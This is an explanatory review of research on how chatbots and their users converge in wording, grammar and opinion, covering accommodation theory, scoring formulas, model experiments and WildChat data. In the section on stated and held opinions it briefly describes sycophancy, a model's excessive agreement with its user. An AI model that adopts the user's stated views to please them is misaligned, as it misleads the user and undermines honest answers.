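# How chatbots and their users come to speak and think alike

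## What is accommodation, and how is it measured?

Accommodation is the way people adjust how they speak or write in response to the person they are talking to. They speed up or slow down, soften an accent, borrow a word, or shorten their sentences, mostly without noticing. Psychologists and linguists have studied accommodation between people for half a century. It has recently become a question about chatbots too, because many people now talk with them every day. Chatbots such as ChatGPT reply in fluent prose and run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A user's phrasing may drift towards the chatbot's, and the chatbot's towards the user's, and the drift may extend to opinions.

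Most research on chatbots takes its terms and formulas from older work on human conversation, and some disagreements between chatbot studies may come from the formulas rather than the conversations. This section therefore starts with human conversation.

### The social account

Communication accommodation theory grew out of research by the social psychologist Howard Giles and his collaborators on accents and on speakers who switch between two languages. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, date that research to 1973. The theory now also covers gesture, dress and online writing. Its central term is convergence, accommodation that makes two speakers more alike. In an example from Giles, Coupland and Coupland, a person who normally talks at 50 words a minute and meets someone who talks at 100 can converge fully, by speeding up to 100, or partially, by speeding up to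 75. Their survey, *Communication, context, and consequence*, lists many things people converge on, including speech rate, pauses, posture, jokes and the expression of opinions.

Speakers diverge when they make their speech less like the other person's. Giles and Richard Bourhis produced divergence in a Welsh language laboratory, among people who were learning Welsh and valued their Welsh identity. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions in English, including why they were learning a "dying language with a dismal future". They answered that question in broader Welsh accents than they had used for an earlier, neutral one, and some used Welsh words in their replies. One woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

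A speaker can also carry on as before, which is called maintenance. Between ethnic groups, maintenance can be deliberate and take effort. Often only one side adjusts. Japanese listeners give more small acknowledgements ("mmhm", "uh-huh") than American listeners do. In a study of conversations between the two groups, the Americans increased theirs while the Japanese kept to their usual level. Speakers may converge on one feature and diverge on another, so a finding about one feature is weak evidence about others. In another study, women converged with men on the number of words they spoke but diverged from them on laughter.

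The theory's standard answer to why people accommodate is that they want to be liked or to belong. Speakers who score higher on a test of the need for approval converge more on their partner's loudness and pauses. Power matters too. In a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen converged more towards managers than towards workers, and in Taiwanese shops the sales staff converged more towards customers than customers did towards them. But Giles and colleagues accept that practical goals explain some behaviour better than a wish to please does. They cite research in Thailand, where many tourists learn little or none of the language, while locals who live off tourism become proficient in the tourists' languages.

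People also adjust to how they expect their partner to speak. In experiments by Jitendra Thakerar, Giles and Jenny Cheshire, low-status speakers shifted towards the faster, more standard speech they expected from high-status speakers. The high-status speakers slowed down to match the speech they expected from low-status speakers. Because the two had sounded much alike at the start, their speech measurably diverged even though each was trying to converge.

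Convergence can also go too far. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents regardless of how capable they were. The capable residents found it demeaning, while some of the frailer ones found it comforting. This is over-accommodation, which *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) defines as adjustment beyond the level that the other person wants. Studies of chatbots need a separate term, overconvergence, for convergence well beyond what people show towards each other in comparable conversations, whether or not users mind it.

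### Priming, and agreement on terms

In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) offered a rival explanation that doesn't rely on social motives. They argued that conversation partners grow alike through priming. Hearing a word or sentence pattern activates it in the listener's mind, which makes it easier to produce next. The process is largely automatic and takes no effort. It affects sounds, words, grammar and the situation model, which is a person's mental picture of what the conversation is about.

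Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter asked shopkeepers, in Dutch, either "What time do you close?" or "At what time do you close?". The shopkeepers tended to answer "Five o'clock" to the first and "At five o'clock" to the second. Holly Branigan and colleagues had people take turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. If the partner described a cowboy "offering the banana to the robber", participants tended to use the same construction in their next description. If the partner put the robber first, as in "offering the robber the banana", they tended to use that order instead. The effect was stronger when the participant's picture called for the same verb. Pickering and Garrod take this as evidence that similarity at one level increases similarity at others, so that shared words help produce a shared understanding of the situation.

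In ordinary conversation, it is hard to tell whether people converge by reflex or for social reward, because the speaker who converges might also gain by it. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) addresses this by studying film scripts, where a screenwriter writes both sides and wins no approval from either character. The study counted function words, the small grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and negations that people choose mostly without attention, in about 220,000 exchanges from 617 films. Characters converged on all nine classes of function word, though less than Twitter users did in real exchanges. So convergence can occur even when the speaker does not stand to benefit. It may still have a social origin, since the writers may have been reproducing their sense of how conversation sounds.

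In lexical entrainment, two speakers settle on the same word for a thing when other words were available. In experiments by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, people in separate conversations chose the same term for the same common object only about 10% of the time, but within a conversation they settled on a term and kept to it. *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems* (Shi, Sen and Lipani, 2023) gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a "confirmation number". The human agent uses the same term in reply, although "reference number" would have done as well.

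Brennan and Clark held that the partners had made a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to see the object in a certain way. *When conceptual pacts are broken* sets out a competing possibility, that the term sticks merely because someone has used it for that object before. The difference bears on whether people keep using a chatbot's terms in other conversations. Because a pact belongs to one partnership, a speaker should feel free to drop the term with somebody new, whereas a primed or habitual word could turn up anywhere.

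Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that the priming account leaves out the flexible way people tailor their language to a particular partner. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argues for processes that are less automatic without being fully deliberate. Pickering and Garrod, replying in *The interactive-alignment model*, defended the view that speakers need to model the other person's mind very little. One finding they had reported gives some support to both sides. When two people took turns describing cards to a third, and so heard each other without talking to each other, they still copied each other's grammar, but less than people in direct conversation did. An automatic process seems to be at work, but its strength depends on who is talking to whom.

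### When one partner is a machine

These accounts lead to different predictions about how people talk to chatbots. If convergence is priming, people should converge with a chatbot about as much as with a person, as long as its sentences are well formed. If convergence is a way of seeking approval, people should converge only to the extent that they treat the chatbot as someone whose approval matters.

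People may accommodate to computers more readily than they would admit. From 1994 on, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers, an idea known as "computers as social actors". *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) also cites a 1996 experiment in which users adopted a computer's terms for things, and later work in which people wrote differently to bots than to humans. Their motive remains unclear. Giles and his co-workers have asked whether people accommodate to machines out of liking, a sense of belonging to the same group, a wish to look good, or fear. Giles and Gardikiotis conclude that it depends on the setting and on what the user already believes about machines.

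The mechanism is better known for chatbots than for people. When a user sends a message, the software gives the language model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Every word of the reply therefore depends on the user's exact wording, which is in the input. A person usually remembers the gist of what someone said but not the exact words.

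A chatbot can copy its user without any wish to please. People's replies echo earlier turns, even in film scripts, so a model that has learned to continue such text will have learned to echo too. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers people, can then strengthen or weaken the tendency. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared models' replies with the human replies they replaced. The patterns differed, and the researchers suspect that the causes in models and in people are very different. The same accommodation score can therefore have different causes in a user and a chatbot.

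### Similar words, stated opinions, held opinions

Two parties can become alike in their wording, the opinions they state, or the opinions they hold, and evidence of one kind of similarity is weak evidence of the others.

Convergence in wording is the easiest to observe and the least informative. In an example from Pickering and Garrod, two people arguing over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain need a good deal of shared language, and a rough understanding of what each party stands for, to disagree at all. Pickering and Garrod's theory ties speakers' shared words to a shared picture of the topic, but does not claim that they will evaluate it alike. Even the shared picture can fail, as when two people both talk about "John" but mean different people. In Montreal in the 1970s, French-speaking shoppers would converge completely on an English-speaking shop assistant's language,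 using fluent English to reject the assistant and ask for a French-speaking one.

A stated opinion is a claim that someone makes in the conversation, such as that a policy is unjust or that an essay is good. People adjust their stated opinions to their company, as they do their accents, and one reason is to win approval. Someone who voices agreement may not have changed their mind. A held opinion lasts after the partner has gone and shows in what the person says to others, in private answers or in choices. To detect a change in a held opinion, a researcher has to ask about it before and after the conversation, preferably some time after and in words that the partner did not supply.

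The distinction between stated and held views still applies to chatbots in practice, though whether they hold opinions at all is disputed. If a model agrees with a user about taxation but gives its usual answer to the next user in a fresh conversation, only its statements have changed. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with its user. A shift that appeared in fresh conversations with everyone would be closer to a change in a held view.

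Opinions can also influence how people speak. Joan Welkowitz and Stanley Feldstein found that partners who believed they had similar attitudes and personalities converged more in the length of their pauses than partners who believed they were unlike. So if users who write like a chatbot also agree with it more, the correlation alone doesn't show whether the chatbot's wording influenced their opinions or their agreement led them to write like it.

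### Style matching

The most common measures of convergence count function words, such as prepositions, because people use them whatever the topic and rarely monitor them. Researchers usually take their word lists from the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which sorts function words into classes. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used nine of these classes, containing 451 words in total.

Style matching compares two rates. If *a* is the percentage of one speaker's words that fall into a class, and *b* the percentage for the other speaker, the score is

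1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If articles make up 8% of one speaker's words and 5% of the other's, the difference is 3 and the sum is 13, so the score is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77. The score is 1 when the rates are identical and 0 when only one speaker uses the class. Researchers calculate a score for each class and average the results.

The formula is symmetric, so swapping *a* and *b* leaves the score at 0.77. The score therefore cannot show which side adapted to the other, or whether either did. It is also unstable on short texts. A six-word question with no article scores 0 against any reply that contains one, even if both are ordinary. Two people who have never interacted will still match fairly well if both write standard English, because English needs articles and prepositions at roughly steady rates. A score of 0.77 thus means little without something to compare it with.

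Blevins and colleagues had language models write one speaker's turns in existing dialogues and scored each reply for similarity to the turn before it. For comparison, they also scored the human's original reply and a turn picked at random from elsewhere in the same collection. The random turn shows how much similarity to expect from the shared language and genre alone, and the human reply shows how much a person converged at that same point.

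The within-versus-between design applies the same idea to whole conversations. For example, a user's function words might match her own chatbot's at 0.82, but match the chatbot's turns in other people's conversations at only 0.76 on average (both figures are invented). The difference of 0.06 is the similarity specific to this pairing. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) applied such a design to both sides of 1,319 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations shared with users' consent. Tracking the difference turn by turn can also show whether the similarity grows.

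Subtracting the similarity between strangers doesn't remove the effect of a shared topic. A user and a chatbot working on a cover letter will both write "I" and "my" a great deal, and strangers debugging code will not, so part of the gap comes from the topic. Drawing the strangers from conversations on the same subject would reduce the problem.

### Directional coordination

To find out who follows whom, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used a score that treats one speaker's turn as a trigger. A speaks and B replies. For a given feature, such as containing at least one negation, B's coordination towards A is

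P(B uses it, given that A just did) − P(B uses it)

If B uses a negation in 80% of replies to turns that contained one, and in 60% of all replies, the score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A score of zero means A's use made no difference, and a negative score means divergence. Swapping the roles of A and B gives a separate score for the other direction. Real scores tend to be small. In the two collections of human conversation that Blevins used for comparison, the average score across function words was between 0.02 and 0.04.

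The score is deliberately asymmetric. If A says only "What?", that turn contains no article. A correlation would count an article in B's reply as a mismatch, though it is hardly a failure to accommodate. The directional score instead compares how often B uses a feature after A has used it with how often B uses it in general.

This has an awkward consequence. B's overall rate is itself a mixture of the replies that followed a use by A and the replies that did not:

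P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A)

Subtract this from P(B given A), collect the terms, and the score becomes

(1 − P(A)) × (P(B given A) − P(B given not A))

The second bracket is B's responsiveness in the ordinary sense, or how much more often B uses the feature when A has just used it than when A has not. The first bracket is the share of A's turns that lack the feature. It depends only on A and shrinks towards zero as A comes to use the feature in every turn. In the table, B always uses the feature at a rate of 0.80 after A has used it and 0.40 otherwise, and only A's frequency of use changes.

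| Share of A's turns with the feature | Share of B's replies with it | Directional score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

B is equally responsive in every row of the table. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee noted that a rise in A's use could lower the score because it might reduce B's rate after a trigger. In the table, the score falls even when that rate stays constant, because B's overall rate rises toward it.

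This may do little harm when people trade short remarks, but chatbots write at length. If each word has an 8% chance of being an article, independently of the rest, a ten-word turn contains at least one article 57% of the time and a fifty-word turn 98% of the time. A reply of several paragraphs almost certainly contains one. A user's score for following the chatbot's articles is then close to zero, whatever the user does. The chatbot's score for following the user is also limited, because a score can never exceed 1 − P(B). When B is a chatbot that uses articles in 98% of its replies, its score can be at most 0.02. Scores can vary more for rarer features, such as negations or particular nouns.

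Conversations in the usual collections differ greatly in length. Blevins reports an average of about 2,560 tokens per conversation, counting both speakers, for the English WildChat sample, and about 240 for the human technical-support conversations used for comparison, which have the same average number of turns. A user's score towards ChatGPT and a person's score towards another person are therefore not quite on the same scale, even though both come from the same formula. One remedy is to report the second bracket on its own, but this requires enough turns without the feature to estimate B's behaviour after them, and few long replies lack it. Another is to trim all turns to a similar length.

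Turn length can also raise the score, even when nobody copies anybody. Suppose half of all exchanges consist of two fifty-word turns and half of two ten-word turns, with articles falling at random at the same 8% rate. If A's turn contains an article, the exchange is more likely to be a long one, so B's turn is more likely to contain an article too. The score comes out at about 0.06, which is higher than the averages given above for real human conversation.

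Topic can inflate the score in the same way, especially for nouns. A user who asks about a contract will get a reply with the word "contract" in it. Across many pooled conversations, the word is rare overall but very common right after someone has used it, so the score is high even though the chatbot had little choice. Blevins kept, where the language allowed it, only nouns that have at least one synonym, which helps, though a dictionary synonym doesn't always fit. For function words, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each turn with the partner's immediate reply and then with the partner's next turn after that, which is still likely to be on the same subject. Convergence was lower at the later turn for every class of word, sometimes much lower, and topic alone would not produce so quick a drop.

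The last confound concerns time. The directional score measures the rate of copying, which can stay steady whether or not the user and chatbot grow more alike. A user might echo the chatbot's negations at 0.20 in both the second turn and the tenth but return to old habits after each reply, so the two would be no more alike at the end than at the start. Or each echo might have a lasting effect, so that the user's general style moved closer to the chatbot's while the score stayed level. Blevins raises this second possibility to explain why a flat score need not contradict the growing similarity in users' pronouns that Chen and colleagues report.

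The directional score would not detect complete adoption of a word. A user who permanently took up a word the chatbot often uses, and put it into every message, would use it equally often after replies with and without it, so the word would score zero. To detect that kind of change, researchers need samples of the person's language from before they used the chatbot and from outside the conversation.

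## How far do chatbots copy the style of the person they talk to?

The main controlled evidence comes from a study by Blevins and colleagues, who had models take over one side of existing human conversations. Each model read at least the first five turns, then wrote the sixth, eighth, tenth and so on in place of the original speaker. The other speaker's lines stayed as they were.

The conversations came from three English collections: 707 everyday dialogues written by language learners, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 radio interviews from the American broadcaster NPR. The sixteen models belonged to two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Each family had four sizes, and across both families the sizes ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each size came in a pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text,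 and an instruction-tuned version, which had also gone through post-training. Pairing each model with each collection gives 48 cases, and the percentages below are shares of those 48.

In one dialogue, a customer says, "I will take ten roses." The human florist replies, "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" and a model replies, "Do you want them delivered?" Blevins and colleagues scored both replies, and a random turn from another conversation, against the customer's line.

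Blevins and colleagues scored four features. They used the style-matching formula for two, the length of the reply and its function words. For the third, they counted the proper nouns that the reply shared with the previous turn. The fourth, token novelty, was the share of the reply's distinct words that did not occur in the previous turn, so a lower score means more copying. Their printed formula for novelty computes the opposite, the share of words that did occur there. But the random turns score higher than the real replies, which makes sense only if the scores count new words.

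The table gives the scores for the everyday dialogues, with the lowest and highest of the eight models of each type.

| Feature | Random turn | Human reply | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length match | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Function-word match | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Names shared, per 100 replies | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4–2.2 | 3.7–6.7 |
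| Share of new words | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.70–0.76 |

Models' replies nearly always resembled the previous turn more than a random turn did, including in 44 of the 48 cases on average function-word scores. They also often resembled it more than the human reply did, which is called overconvergence. Models converged significantly more than humans in 79.2% of cases on token novelty, 62.5% on length and 35.4% on proper nouns. For individual classes of function word, the figure ranged from 10.4% to 56.25%.

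The best-supported result is that pretrained models took about a third of their words from the previous turn in the everyday dialogues and film scripts, while people took about a quarter.

The length result is much less secure. For all sixteen models, the published table lists the same length scores, to five decimal places, for the radio interviews as for the film scripts. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it affects a third of the cases. In the everyday dialogues, only two models exceeded humans at the strictest significance level reported, and five fell short. The researchers also cut every reply off at 40 tokens, although turns in the interviews average about 48 words, so we can learn little from the experiment about the long answers that chatbots usually give.

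Function-word scores have a different problem because two turns can match when neither contains the feature. Only 27% of the previous turns in the everyday dialogues contained a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will match most of the others by default. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer than people, and it fell short about as often whether or not the previous turn had one (28.6% and 24.1%). The florist's "some" counted against the human, while the model's plain question about delivery counted as a match. Blevins and colleagues accept that at least part of the apparent overconvergence on quantifiers comes from this. A directional score would measure whether the model uses a quantifier more often after the user has, so a model could not raise its score just by leaving them out.

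### Training and size

Pretrained models usually converged more than their instruction-tuned versions, most clearly in the Gemma family. Proper nouns were the exception, as the table shows. In the film scripts, too, instruction-tuned models repeated two to four times as many names as people did. Radio hosts and guests repeat names often, about 26 per 100 replies, and most models of both types repeated fewer.

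Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to fit its input closely, while instruction tuning encourages it to add new information. That would also explain why instruction-tuned models repeat more names but fewer words overall, since a helpful answer often names the thing the user asked about and then says something new about it.

Some of the difference may arise because the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than people or its pretrained version did. When told where the over-the-counter medicine was, it wrote "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?", while the pretrained version wrote "Thank you." Frequent use of conjunctions lowers the match with any turn that has none, even if the model responds to its partner as much as it did before instruction tuning.

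The evidence on model size is weaker than the study's abstract implies. Larger models tended to converge less, but none of the 24 correlations between size and convergence was statistically significant. Each correlation was based on only eight models, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

A further analysis compared each model's first reply with all five turns before it. People resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and on most features the models followed the same pattern. Proper nouns were again an exception, with a sharp rise in copying from the latest turn. A model that took over the florist's part thus generally wrote more like the florist than like the customer, partly continuing a character that someone else had written. In ordinary use, a chatbot's earlier turns are its own, so it may copy itself and its partner in different proportions.

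### Two models in conversation

Word counts can miss similarities in grammar. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested whether two models in conversation grow more alike in how they build sentences. They set up 17 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a different instruction about style. One was told to be "poetic and evocative", and another "hesitant and unsure", with fragmented sentences. Every version talked to every other about what makes a good day. The team did the same with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. After removing conversations that got stuck in loops, they had 124 from GPT-4o and 135 from Llama.

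A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, broke each sentence into grammatical rules. "Gave the policeman a toy" uses a rule that builds a verb phrase from a verb and two noun phrases. For every rule a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether the partner had used it in the first half, then checked for it in the first half of a random other conversation. If the rules appeared more often in the same conversation than in the random one, the difference counts as adaptation.

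For GPT-4o, the odds of finding a grammar rule of average frequency were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in a different one. The same analysis of 650 telephone calls between people gave about 26%. For Llama the increase was either 44% or 66%, because the paper's text and table give different coefficients. GPT-4o therefore adapted its grammar about as much as people do, with no sign of overconvergence, though the calls covered many topics and the models' conversations only one.

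To follow the change over time, Kandra and colleagues ran 520 more conversations per model between two of the versions, one told to be smooth and reassuring and the other told to be analytical and precise. They split the conversations into 200-word stretches and compared how often each version used each rule. The two grew steadily more alike over twelve stretches, with the largest change at the start.

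This second result could also have arisen without either speaker responding to the other. Both were the same model, and an instruction given at the start may lose force as a conversation gets longer, so both versions may have grown more alike by drifting back to the model's default style. The first analysis largely avoids this problem, because fading instructions would also make speakers in different conversations more alike. The second does not, because it pooled the speakers' rules across all conversations. Tracking the reassuring version while it talked to a copy of itself would show how far its style drifts without the other version's influence.

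### What happens inside the model

A document usually keeps to one style. If the first paragraph has short sentences and contractions, the second probably does too, so a model predicts the next word better if it continues in that style. Blevins and colleagues think this is the main reason models converge on their users' style, since pretraining uses complete documents, many of them by a single author. If they are right, the model matches the preceding text, whoever wrote it.

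Tests on pretrained models support this, because post-training cannot have caused those models' behaviour. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven such models a sentence followed by the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the", and let them finish it. If the first sentence had the form "gave a toy to the man", the models became more likely to write that the student sent something *to* somebody. If it had the form "gave the man a toy", they became more likely to write that the student sent somebody something. The effect was stronger when the second sentence was about a person from the first. Completions that reused the grammar also reused more of the words and meaning, much as Pickering and Garrod described in people.

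Researchers have traced part of the copying to attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model chooses its next token. The simplest copying heads are induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that if token *b* followed token *a* earlier in the text, an induction head makes *b* more likely to come next when *a* appears again. For example, once a user has written "confirmation number", a model that has just written "confirmation" is more likely to write "number". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies a second set of heads that copy whole words by their meaning, which the model can express in another language.

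Language models also have a more general tendency to repeat words from their context, even words that appear only once. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) placed a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes, and the model became more likely to answer "Promotion". Across their tests, the probability of repeating the word sometimes rose ten- to a hundredfold, though it usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. They called this effect contextual entrainment and found it in every model they tried, with or without instruction tuning.

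An increase of that size rarely changes a factual answer when the model is confident. It could matter more for style, where several wordings are equally good. If "reference number" and "confirmation number" are both suitable, a slight push towards the user's term may determine which one the model uses.

Researchers test whether particular attention heads cause the effect by setting those heads' output to zero. Niu and colleagues greatly reduced contextual entrainment by switching off 3% to 10% of the heads. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the test to whole sentences. When a sentence had already appeared in the prompt, each of its tokens became roughly seven times as likely on average. Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of heads cut the effect, measured in log-probability, by about half. Switching off the same number of random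 heads did almost nothing.

These heads appear to be fairly general. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched for them separately in 19 kinds of word relation and repeatedly found many of the same ones. But they aren't the whole mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small models, removing a feed-forward block in the same layer as the strongest induction head damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more.

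The head-removal experiments measured repeated words or sentences in short artificial prompts, and none tested whether the same heads make a model match a partner's pronouns or sentence length. Repeating the turn-replacement study with the heads switched off would test this directly. If the copying heads cause overconvergence, the share of new words should rise towards the human level.

### What post-training and size change

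Post-training seems to reduce the effect of the pull toward repetition on a model's answers more than it reduces the pull itself. Liu and Chu compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase in log-probability for a repeated sentence was 2.11 before instruction tuning and 2.14 after it. But adding extra statements to the prompt lowered the pretrained version's accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points, and the tuned version's by only about 10. This suggests that instruction-tuned models still have the copying mechanism, but that other parts of the network override it more often.

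That would help explain why they reuse fewer words in the turn-replacement study. Post-training could still favour some kinds of matching, if the people who write or rate example answers like to see their own terms repeated. No experiment has yet isolated that effect. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same answers, with one group of raters rewarding replies that repeat the user's terms and another rewarding paraphrase.

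Model size has opposite effects on different kinds of copying. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters in *Better and Worse with Scale*. As the models grew, the influence of a false statement, such as one naming Munich as the capital of Germany, fell to about a quarter of its original strength, while the influence of a random word more than doubled. They suggest that larger models are better both at picking up patterns from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they have learned. A random word creates no such conflict, so only the first ability changes its influence.

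Liu and Chu tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence exactly, but that the context did more to raise the probability of other sentences on a similar topic. They interpret this as larger models extracting more of the topic or style from the context and relying less on exact words. If so, larger models may converge less in the words they reuse but not in their broader style.

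### A style of their own

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models complete Reddit and YouTube texts by writers of higher and lower social status, then compared the results with the originals on 94 measures of style. The models adjusted only slightly to either group, sometimes caricatured its style, and imitated higher-status writers better. This is consistent with the overconvergence on words, since a reply can borrow a third of its vocabulary from the previous turn and still lack the features that mark a social group.

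Newer models keep recognisable habits even when asked to imitate a writer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026) compares product-style reviews by people with imitations by models including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the human reviews, followed by Claude Opus, while the GPT, DeepSeek and Grok models were further away. Deliberate imitation is a different task from drifting towards a partner unprompted, so these results don't measure convergence, but they do suggest that a model's own strong style can limit it. The controlled evidence on convergence comes from Gemma 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the chatbots of late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

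### Is it accommodation?

Blevins and colleagues point out that language models lack the social and communicative goals that drive accommodation in people. Kandra and colleagues avoid the terms "alignment" and "priming" for the same reason and use "adaptation" instead. Niu and colleagues likewise say their term "contextual entrainment" implies no link to lexical entrainment in people.

A good reply to this objection is that convergence is defined by what speakers do. Researchers measured it in people long before they agreed on why it happens. The priming account needs no social motive, and even film characters converge. If the word required a motive, researchers would have to establish the motive in every human case before using it.

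Post-training might also have the same effect as a wish to please. If raters prefer replies that match their own style, training will strengthen matching, whether or not the model has anything like that wish. But the evidence so far gives little support to this as a general explanation of style matching, because models already match style before post-training, and most kinds of matching are weaker after it.

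The other half of the definition raises a more serious problem. It says that speakers adjust *in response to the person they are talking to*, but a model pulled towards "Promotion" is responding to a stray word that nobody said to it. Much of what looks like accommodation could be the same indiscriminate copying, and the model may use the user's message only because it is the nearest text. The zigzag in the turn-by-turn scores shows that models do distinguish between speakers, but they follow the role they have taken over more closely than they follow their partner.

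An experiment could test whether a chatbot is accommodating its user or only copying from context. Researchers could give it the same passage either as the user's own message or as a document the user has pasted in, with the same request each time. If the reply matched the passage's style equally in both cases, "copying from context" would be the better description. If it matched more closely when the words were the user's own, the chatbot would be accommodating the user in the ordinary behavioural sense, whether or not it had a motive.

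## In real conversations, who adapts more, the chatbot or the user?

In recorded conversations, the chatbot adapts more than the user on most measures researchers have tried. The size of the gap is harder to determine because chatbots write long answers and users mostly write short messages, and this difference in length alone can create a gap between their scores.

Much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a set of conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from two free public chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The conversations came from about 205,000 internet addresses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies in 76% of the conversations. Users could adapt to the chatbot only in the roughly 41% of conversations that went beyond a single question and answer.

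### Turn by turn

Blevins took up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages, all with two to ten exchanges, and calculated the directional score separately for ChatGPT and its users. The score measures how much more often one side uses a feature right after the other has used it than it does in general. For comparison, Blevins also scored 5,000 everyday English dialogues between people and 5,000 English technical-support chats between people about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. The table gives some of the English scores. For Ubuntu, the ranges cover the people asking for help and the people giving it.

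| Feature | ChatGPT | Its users | Everyday dialogues | Ubuntu chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average of nine classes | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.020–0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.011–0.012 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.019–0.020 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.024–0.025 |
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT scores about twice as high as its users on function words and three times as high on nouns. The users score much as people do with each other. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT overconverges, as the models in the turn-replacement study did, while people accommodate a language model just as they would another person. In Blevins's view, people do this because accommodation is largely unconscious, so their ordinary conversational habits apply once a chatbot writes fluently enough.

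ChatGPT coordinated more than its users did in all eight languages, by a factor of two to three on function words and three to four on nouns. English was in the middle of the range, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on how well the model handles the language. But Blevins had human conversations only in English, so the results for the other seven languages don't show whether ChatGPT coordinates more than people would.

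The average for function words depends heavily on negations. Without them, the average of the other eight classes is 0.050 for ChatGPT, 0.029 for its users, 0.041 for the everyday dialogues and about 0.023 for the Ubuntu chats. ChatGPT scored higher than people in the Ubuntu chats on every class, but people in the everyday dialogues scored higher than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. The evidence that ChatGPT overconverges on function words is therefore much stronger in comparison with the Ubuntu chats than with the everyday dialogues.

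Blevins suggests that users may follow ChatGPT's negations so closely because ChatGPT follows theirs even more closely, but this doesn't explain why ChatGPT does so. One likely reason is that negations carry more of a message's content than articles do. If a user writes that some code doesn't run, a helpful reply will often begin by restating the problem, including the negation. Long replies also limit a chatbot's score less for negations than for articles or prepositions. ChatGPT's score of 0.213 is possible only if at least 21% of its replies contained no negation.

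The near-zero scores for people are not typical of all human conversation either. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found that film characters did converge in their use of negations.

### Nouns and long replies

The gap in nouns is the largest and the easiest to explain without accommodation. Blevins tracked the 100 most common nouns in each collection, and many of them are hard to replace in an answer. The English WildChat list includes "function", "class", "file" and "error", whose dictionary synonyms would mostly confuse a programmer. The Chinese list includes the words for "coupon" and "buzzer", which have few alternatives in any context, and ChatGPT's noun score was highest in Chinese, at 0.590.

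Answering questions can't be the whole explanation, though. The helpers in the Ubuntu chats also answered questions, but their noun score was no higher than that of the people they helped. Length probably accounts for much of the difference. Turns in the Ubuntu chats average about 20 tokens, so a helper might write only "try reinstalling it". ChatGPT's replies in WildChat average more than 400 tokens, enough to name the program, the file and the error several times. A user who answers with one line has far fewer chances to repeat ChatGPT's nouns.

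With function words, long replies instead lower the user's score, as the formula showed. If a feature appears in 90% of ChatGPT's replies, a score of 0.035 means that the user is 35 percentage points more likely to use the feature after a reply that has it than after one that doesn't. If the feature appears in only 50% of a friend's messages, the same score means a difference of only 7 points.

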